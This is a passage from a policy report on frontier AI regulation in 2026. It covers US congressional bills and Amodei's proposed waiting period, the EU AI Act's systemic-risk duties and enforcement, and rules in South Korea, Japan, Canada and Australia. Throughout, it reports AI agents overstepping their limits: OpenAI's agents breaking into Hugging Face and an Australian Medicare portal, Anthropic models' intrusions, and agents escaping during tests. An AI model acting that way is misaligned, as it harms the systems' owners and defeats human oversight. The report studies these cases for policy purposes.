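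Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. The president accepted part of the factual case for frontier laws by signing a document about models that hack other people's computers, but he left it to the companies to act.

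### Four proposals in Congress

The table compares four proposals for binding rules. The entry for the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced as H.R. 9925, is based on the bill's text, and the other entries are based on published accounts. Anthropic's draft is a private document that the company showed to legislators in October, and Senator Cantwell has published principles but no bill.

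| Proposal | Harm it is aimed at | Who is covered | Who may halt a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | The Commerce Secretary, by order | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
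| Anthropic's draft | The same figures, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some rules on the same three subjects |
| Cantwell's framework | Includes loss of control, dangerous cyber abilities and unsafe self-improvement | Frontier developers | Depends on the bill that follows | Depends on the bill that follows |
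| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Systems with certain abilities, whether or not they have caused harm | Developers of advanced AI | Nobody needs to: the Act bans release and pauses development | None reported |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53 but adds help with cyber weapons. It sets two higher tiers of developer. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would avoid the main duties, as it does in California. Anthropic's draft would cover such a laboratory once it spent $1 billion a year.

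Very large developers would also need a licensed outside body to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No state frontier law sets a standard like this, but it could still allow large risks. A model worth $12 billion a year to its customers could pass with a 10 per cent yearly chance of an accident costing $100 billion, because the expected yearly loss would be $10 billion.

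Failing the assessment would not by itself take a model off the market. The assessor must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary if it finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists today even if the disaster might be years away, but a judge could well give "imminent" its ordinary meaning. Anthropic's draft requires a "foreseeable, imminent risk", as reported by Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) interprets as a near-term risk. A general worry that a model was speeding up AI research would probably not be enough.

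The proposals also differ in how quickly the federal government could act. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department must first persuade a judge in Washington, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue a provisional order that takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer may demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must present the evidence, but until there is a final order, a court can consider only constitutional challenges to the power itself. Final orders last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew them only by making a new finding.

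Officials halted Anthropic's two models for 18 days in June 2026, and this bill would let them do so again without a judge's approval. They would have to send the order to Congress within three days, which is an improvement on what happened in June, but they would have to publish it only if it is final. The bill also forbids any other federal official, including the president, to halt a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that preferred export controls could try to avoid this ban by giving a different reason.

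The Sanders-Casar bill avoids arguments about imminence, but its reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. If any one of the listed abilities is enough, such as speeding up AI research, some models might already qualify, since Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a system must have all of them, a developer could comply by ensuring that people can switch it off. Many supporters of a ban might accept that outcome if someone could verify that the switch worked.

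### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published five principles for federal legislation, which go well beyond his company's draft bill. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) sets them out one by one:

1. Companies assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as releasing it, and disclose serious incidents.
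2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones.
5. The authorities can stop the training or use of a very capable model whose safeguards have not kept up.

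The waiting period is the newest idea. Its effect depends on how much each model speeds up development of the next. If a new model does research twice as fast as its predecessor, and the company keeps using the predecessor while it waits, each day of waiting delays the next generation by half a day.

| Waiting period | Next generation, if it would have taken 180 days | Next generation, if it would have taken 60 days | Most generations in a year, if each model builds the next |
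|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | 60 days | No limit |
| 14 days | 187 days | 67 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 210 days | 90 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 225 days | 105 days | 4 |

The same wait therefore slows development proportionally more as it gets faster, which is what Amodei wants from a "speed limit". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself and may lengthen it. In the example, a 14-day wait adds only a week to each generation. The proposed law would also exempt safety and alignment testing. Companies and regulators would probably argue about which work qualifies, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful.

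If a company trained two generations a year, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about nine to thirteen weeks a year in this example, a large part of an American lead of about 30 weeks. Amodei proposes stricter export controls in response. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access to data centres from there, to give American companies room to develop their models more carefully. Trump cites competition with China to argue for lighter rules.

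Supporters of a ban rejected the plan within hours. Amodei had written that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and Representative Casar replied that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams (2026) reports. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety group, said that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. The table partly supports his claim, since four to six generations a year could be very fast if each were a large improvement.

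Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected more fundamentally that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so a regulator judging one model at a time would give companies a "stamp of approval" to continue dangerously. Amodei's second and fifth principles do depend on tests that work, but the waiting period applies to every new frontier model whatever the tests find.

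Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it. He said the company had supported only one federal bill, its own draft, and that this bill attempted none of what the essay recommends. The two documents conflict on the most important points. The essay would let the authorities stop training when safeguards lag, while the draft allows a halt only for an imminent catastrophe. The essay would also leave states largely free to pass stricter laws, but the draft overrides some state laws. Amodei promises to make his five principles a priority in Washington. Bullock proposed testing that promise by having someone write the strong bill the essay describes and asking whether Anthropic supports it.

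### The midterms and public opinion

According to Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strong AI rules, Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will be one of the new Democratic members of the House, where the bill to override SB 53 began.

An exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. On the same day, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. These results show that AI mattered to the election, but many of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills and local building sites rather than catastrophic risk. Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the swing.

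The polls on safety rules are more direct. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. The figures match a Gallup survey from spring 2025, in which the alternative was to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The question covered data security as well as safety, so some respondents may have been thinking of privacy, and they did not have to say how long a delay they would accept. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026, so it does not measure the public's reaction to them. Wiblin also cites a finding that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

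These answers are a problem for politicians who oppose safety rules on competitiveness grounds, because most of their own voters say they would accept slower progress. However, the answers don't show that voters support any particular bill.

### Why the veto still matters

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. H.R. 9925 went to two House committees in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), so its sponsors will probably have to introduce it again.

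In the new Congress, a bill will usually need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. This is plausible because Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn already want action on AI. Trump remains in office until January 2029 and has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If everyone votes, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to vote against Trump.

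The veto affects what legislators write as well as what they pass. Wiblin expects that a bill with enough Republican support to survive a veto might be too weak to be worth much. He thinks Congress could instead attach AI provisions to bills the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill, and could require company staff to testify under oath about their models. Measures that many Republicans like, including tighter export controls and better protection of model weights, might pass by large margins. Most of these can be presented as helping the country against China, so the competitiveness argument may help them pass. A waiting period or a ban would be much harder to pass.

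### Pre-emption with weak duties or strong ones

Pre-emption determines which level of government makes the rules but leaves open how strict they are, so legislators who disagree about safety can still support it for the sake of competitiveness. In the FRONTIER Act's launch statement, published on Rep. Jay Obernolte's website, the Democrat Scott Peters praised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Backers of the 2025 moratorium had also wanted one national framework, but they would have suspended state laws before a replacement existed.

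In June 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years and required large developers to plan for risks and report incidents, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which replaced it in July, has no time limit but overrides state laws on only three aspects of catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors say in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that they are targeting SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

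For the largest developers, the federal duties would mostly be stricter than California's. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if it injured nobody, so they would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. Federal officials would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which California lets companies write for themselves. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports and sue under the federal law.

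The bill stops states from imposing these duties on any AI developer, but it places federal duties only on developers above the computing threshold, which officials may raise but not lower. A company that built a dangerous model with less computation would not have to give a safety plan to either the federal government or California, and only a new Act of Congress could change that. Governor Newsom gave the danger of smaller models as his reason for vetoing SB 1047, and under this bill his successors could do little about that danger.

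The bill would also block part of California's programme. The state probably could not require independent testing for catastrophic risk, as its November report recommends. Its proposed emergency shutdown power might survive, because a shutdown is not a disclosure, an audit or a report, but a court could find that it conflicts with the federal power. Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI could continue, because the bill does not pre-empt general laws such as public nuisance.

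In his essay, Amodei suggests a compromise in which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. He would also keep companies liable in ordinary lawsuits even when they comply with the new rules. A federal minimum would extend strong duties to the whole country without blocking stronger ones, but companies would not get the single set of rules that makes pre-emption attractive to them. That drawback looks small for the largest laboratories, which can meet most of the California and New York laws with one safety framework, but it would grow if several states adopted conflicting tests or shutdown powers.

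Neither side can pass its preferred version alone, because Democrats can now block pre-emption with weak duties and Trump can veto strong duties without pre-emption. A deadlock leaves the state laws in force, which gives developers who want a national rule a reason to accept stricter duties in return for it. That reason grows stronger as California and the states that copy it pass more laws.

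## The European Union: duties for the largest models kept, other rules delayed

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is still debating. Its AI Act has placed binding duties on the developers of the largest models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's other rules to ease the burden on business, but it appears to have kept these duties unchanged. One likely reason is that these duties fall mainly on American companies.

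### From systemic risk to legal duties

Article 3(65) of the Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that significantly affects the EU market. The effect can come from a model's wide reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A model that helped someone manipulate voters across Europe could pose a systemic risk without endangering anyone's life.

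Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it must change the threshold when technical progress makes it outdated. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model is harmless. These provisions partly answer the complaint that computation is a crude measure of danger, and they are more flexible than the FRONTIER Act, under which officials could raise the threshold but not lower it.

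The Act's compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's and applies regardless of revenue. If a training run at the Californian threshold costs tens of millions of dollars, one at the European threshold costs a few million. A well-funded start-up with no sales could therefore have the same duties as OpenAI.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to do four things:

- evaluate the model by current methods, including trying to make it misbehave;
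- assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against attack.

Developers don't need official approval before they release a model. But the Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92, and under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. This gives the EU a limited power to halt a model's distribution, which California and New York lack.

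### The 2023 fight over self-regulation

Negotiators almost dropped these duties. The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI and had no special rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament added duties for developers of "foundation models", and by October 2023 negotiators were moving towards stricter duties for the most powerful models.

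In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy rejected that plan. In a joint paper seen by Reuters, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish *model cards* describing what their models could do and where they failed. At first, nobody would punish a company that broke its code. The three governments argued that the risk came from how people applied AI. Governor Newsom took a similar view a year later.

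They were also protecting companies that hoped to compete with American laboratories. France had Mistral AI, a start-up founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral while he campaigned against strict rules. The concern for these companies was reasonable, since a young company has fewer lawyers than Google to help it comply with such rules. But self-regulation would also have freed Google and OpenAI from binding duties, and those two companies were much closer to building a dangerous model.

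Negotiators settled the dispute in December 2023. Developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, with exemptions for many open-source models, and the safety duties would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 was probably above that threshold at the time, and Google's largest Gemini model may have been, but no European model was. The three governments also got a code of practice that companies could help to shape, although it was backed by fines. President Macron still complained that Europe was going to regulate things it no longer produced.

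The competitiveness argument therefore didn't prevent binding duties, but it probably influenced which companies they applied to. The threshold protected Mistral only briefly. Epoch AI estimates that the company's Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, exceeded it.

### The code of practice

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began to apply. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

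A developer that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework and use it to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, and it may continue to develop or sell a model only while the risk stays within those limits. It must normally use outside evaluators, and it must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

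The developer still chooses its own limits, as it does under SB 53, but the AI Office sees the reasoning and can object that the limits are too loose. California can mainly check whether a developer follows its own plan.

The code also sets deadlines for first reports of incidents. A developer has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health, rights or property.

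Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and code would badly damage innovation. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He predicted that it would slow frontier model development in Europe and hold back the European companies that build on those models.

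xAI's choice is useful evidence, because a company that disliked the code in general still accepted the part about catastrophic risk. Meta, like any company outside the code, must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to *Article 55*, an online guide to that provision. Refusing therefore costs a developer the convenience of a ready-made method and may bring closer scrutiny.

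### What the Omnibus postponed

A week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk uses. The Commission let the duties for models begin on time, but in November 2025 it proposed delaying the high-risk rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

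The Commission presented the package as a response to Draghi's diagnosis. It said businesses would spend less time on paperwork and more on innovation and growth, and estimated that its digital simplifications would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Another, more practical reason for the package was that European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards on how companies could comply with the high-risk rules.

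The final law relies heavily on this second reason. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The law also extends some of the help for small and medium-sized companies to companies that have outgrown that category. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

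| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Systemic-risk duties | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | No change found |

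The Commission's consolidated text of Article 51 shows no changes from the Omnibus, so the definition of a systemic-risk model is the same. The duties also seem unchanged. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, a week after the Omnibus took effect, the Commission was still telling developers of the most advanced models to address the risks of weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. The Omnibus even strengthened the AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

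One possible reason for the difference is that the code already explained how frontier developers could comply, so the Commission's complaint about missing standards didn't apply to them. Another is that very few companies were involved. The European Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that only "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. But the high-risk rules affect European employers, banks, hospitals and manufacturers, which can all complain to their own governments.

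The Omnibus also weakened a rule that had been in force since February 2025. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. So the fact that the duties for the largest models had already begun to apply does not by itself explain why they were kept.

The attack on Hugging Face can't be the reason either, because the European Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June and the Council of member states on 29 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked. The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview that spring may have made lawmakers more cautious, but the preamble begins by citing practical problems with the Act, not new dangers from frontier models.

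### Questions about escaped agents

The Commission has been able to enforce the systemic-risk duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once revenue exceeds €500 million. A laboratory with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, while SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation.

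The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so most of the companies questioned that month were asked about copyright and transparency rather than catastrophic risk.

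The attack on Hugging Face and three intrusions by Anthropic's models, which the company disclosed in July, then became the main test of the Act. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control, recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor new models.

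On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

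So the EU received at least some reports of a kind that California's law did not require, which is an advantage of its broader reporting duty. Virkkunen's remarks also show the limits of that duty, because a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' answers. It had not accused either company of breaking the law.

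### Does the Act cover a test?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal defence because the incidents happened during tests. Article 2(8), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market.

A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On this reading, the developer has no duty under the Act when it makes the mistake that matters, which is running a test without adequate barriers.

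Bloomberg's sources described a second argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. This argument has better support in the text, because Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development. It would be strongest if the companies were testing models already on sale in Europe, and weakest for a model that nobody outside the laboratory had used. The Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final ruling, which could take years.

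If the defence succeeds, the Act will exclude much of the automated research that worries AISI's directors, and SB 53 will cover more of this research than the Act does. The EU could include it by amending Article 2(8), but that would mean reopening the Act while businesses are asking for fewer rules.

The AI Office also has limited means to check what companies tell it. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Uuk reports that in November 2026 three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked for the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. A new regulation lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand technical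 access to a model, but it is too early to know how well that will work.

### Did the duties survive because Europeans don't pay for them?

The EU's record supports two different verdicts. Supporters of frontier laws can say that the EU kept its catastrophic-risk duties despite two attempts to remove or delay them, one by three of the largest member states in 2023 and one by many of Europe's best-known companies in 2025. It kept them even though it was worried enough about competitiveness to postpone other parts of the same law. Supporters can also say that the leading developers signed the code and stayed in the market.

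A sceptic could answer that the duties for the largest models survived because they cost European companies very little. If the high-risk rules had cost 20,000 European businesses €20,000 each a year, the total would have been €400 million a year. The Future Society estimates that the duties cost €1.4 million per model, so a European developer that released two covered models a year would pay €2.8 million. A government that wanted to help its own businesses would therefore delay the high-risk rules and leave the duties alone, whatever it thought about catastrophic risk.

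The sceptic's explanation fits 2026 well. It also fits 2023, when governments fought hardest because they believed their own start-ups were at stake. It doesn't fully explain 2025, when the Commission refused a delay even though Mistral was covered by then and had asked for one. Some smaller European companies also want stricter enforcement. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe had answered the attack on Hugging Face with "silence", according to Soares.

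Even if the sceptic is right, the result may be useful to other governments. A country that mostly buys frontier models can regulate their developers without hurting many of its own companies, although it risks delayed products. It also needs a market too large for developers to abandon, which most countries, unlike the EU, don't have.

Enforcing the duties could make them more expensive for Europeans. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay heavily. If he responded to a fine on OpenAI with tariffs, European carmakers could bear the cost of enforcing a rule on frontier AI. The Commission would then have to decide whether to keep enforcing the duties.

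The other test will come as training gets cheaper. If the Commission leaves the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, more European start-ups will cross it and have the same reasons to ask for relief that Mistral had in 2023. The Commission could raise the threshold for everyone, or exempt harmless models one by one and keep the duties for dangerous ones. If it treated European companies more leniently than American ones with equally capable models, that would be strong evidence for the sceptic.

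## South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia and China

South Korea passed its AI law a few months after the EU. By December 2026 it was the only one of these five countries with safety duties in force for developers of the largest models, and it had not begun to collect fines. Japan and Canada had decided against such duties, while Australia had promised them after dropping a similar plan a year earlier. China has many binding AI rules, but they mostly deal with harms other than catastrophic ones. All five governments want AI investment, so that alone can't explain their different choices.

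### South Korea: duties without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It is meant to protect people's rights and dignity and make the country more competitive in AI, according to CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026). Its safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI. The law firm Cooley's guide, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), gives the compute threshold as 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's. Companies with systems above the threshold may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect users and report on what they have done. Probably no Korean model had reached the threshold when the law took effect, so the duties mainly concern foreign companies that sell in Korea.

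*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called South Korea's rules the world's first legal safety duties for frontier AI. This is true only among national governments, because the EU's duties took effect more than five months earlier and California's three weeks earlier.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to Park (2026). A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that in about half a minute. The grounds for a fine include refusing an inspection and ignoring a corrective order, according to AlgeriaTech, a technology news site. A developer that neglected its safety duties would therefore normally be fined only if it disobeyed a corrective order.

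The government then postponed even these fines. When the Ministry of Science and ICT consulted on the detailed rules in late 2025, it promised a grace period of at least a year in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. According to Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025), the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves. But it described the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium" in official documents quoted in IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

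Accounts differ on what officials can do during the grace period. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reports that fact-finding investigations are also on hold. AlgeriaTech says the ministry can still investigate, and can stop a service that threatens safety. Both could be right if the ministry has kept these powers but chosen not to use them. The power to stop a service matters much more than the fine, because a suspension could cost a large developer millions of dollars a day.

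Korea's moratorium is also milder than the one American senators rejected in 2025, because the duties remain law and the ministry can start fining companies without a new vote. Fines can begin on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, and legislators may have changed the duties by then. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine amendment bills between late June and early August. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would relax the labelling rules for minor edits made with AI, to reduce the burden on companies.

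### Japan: a law without penalties

Early in 2024 the Japanese government seemed to favour strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. That February a team in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted a law under which the state would have designated large developers, required them to test their models and punished those that disobeyed.

In May 2025 Japan's parliament instead passed a law to promote AI research and the use of AI. Article 1, in Japanese Law Translation's English version of the act, describes AI as "a fundamental technology for the development of Japan's economy and society". The act's four chapters cover general principles, government measures, a national AI plan and a headquarters to coordinate policy. It has no chapter on penalties and no separate category for frontier models.

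Under Japan's AI law, companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy. Officials can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance, but the law doesn't let them fine anyone. The Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) says the law is not a regulatory framework focused on the private sector. Ministers expect the law to also apply to foreign companies, according to Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

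Japanese companies often follow official guidance that they could legally ignore, so a law without penalties may have more effect in Japan than in the United States. But nearly all the models that could cause a catastrophe come from abroad, and it is less clear that American developers would follow such guidance. At the end of 2026, Japan therefore depended on foreign developers' goodwill for protection against catastrophic risk, much as Britain did.

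### Canada: no successor to the lapsed bill

Canada tried to legislate before most other countries. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill introduced in June 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" systems. The government later proposed adding duties for general-purpose models. For the most serious offences, a court could have fined a company up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. That is a larger share of revenue than the EU can fine a company for breaching the duties it sets for the largest models.

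The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, ended the parliamentary session. Competitiveness had a lot to do with what followed, though it was not the immediate reason for the lapse. Evan Solomon, the AI minister in Mark Carney's new government, said that Canada would not bring the old bill back wholesale and would not "regulate alone to stifle innovation", according to Hemmadi (2025). He also said he did not want a Wild West. He summed up his approach as "light, tight, right", the source of the title of CPA Ontario's *Light, Tight, Right* (2025).

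Solomon at first said the old bill was "not gone" and that the government would re-examine it, according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*. He later told The Canadian Press that he would revive the bill's privacy rules but not its wide-ranging AI rules, the local news site paNOW reports. By June 2026, the national AI strategy contained plenty of spending but no plans for AI-specific regulation, according to Geist (2026) in *AI for All, Details to Follow*.

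That month Solomon said the government had the tools it needed to deal with the problems undermining public trust in AI. He was referring to bills on privacy, social media, chatbots and deepfakes. As The Logic (2026) describes them, some carry heavy fines, but none would require developers to plan for a biological attack or a model's escape. The strategy came out a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't show whether the summer's events changed ministers' minds.

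Canada is also home to Yoshua Bengio, but his support for frontier rules evidently wasn't enough to produce a law.

### Australia: guardrails dropped, then promised again

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI, including testing, risk management and human oversight. They would have covered advanced general-purpose models as well as high-risk uses. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped them. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a "major reversal" in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* Johnson (2025) wrote in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the government had given business what it wanted.

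According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the plan's stated aim was an economy that would be "more competitive, productive and resilient". Existing regulators would each handle AI in their own fields, advised by a new AI Safety Institute, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. This left nobody responsible for a developer's conduct before a model reached an Australian hospital or bank.

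Ministers had begun to reconsider before they knew of any incident in Australia. In July 2026 they promised national AI standards in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. An OpenAI agent had already got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

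On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he would write binding duties for frontier developers into those standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six. Companies would have to:

- keep their models secure during development and use;
- manage serious risks from them;
- let independent evaluators examine them;
- report incidents rapidly;
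- publish a safety and security framework;
- adapt as the government updates its standards.

A new Australian regulator could impose "significant penalties", but there was no draft bill, compute threshold, maximum fine or start date. The government intends to put the law before parliament in 2027, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, which cites Reuters.

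The breach seems to have influenced the content of these duties more than the decision to write standards. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach, including one to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour. Such a duty could cover an intrusion that injured nobody, which SB 53 did not. Under it, the government would have learned of the breach in August instead of September.

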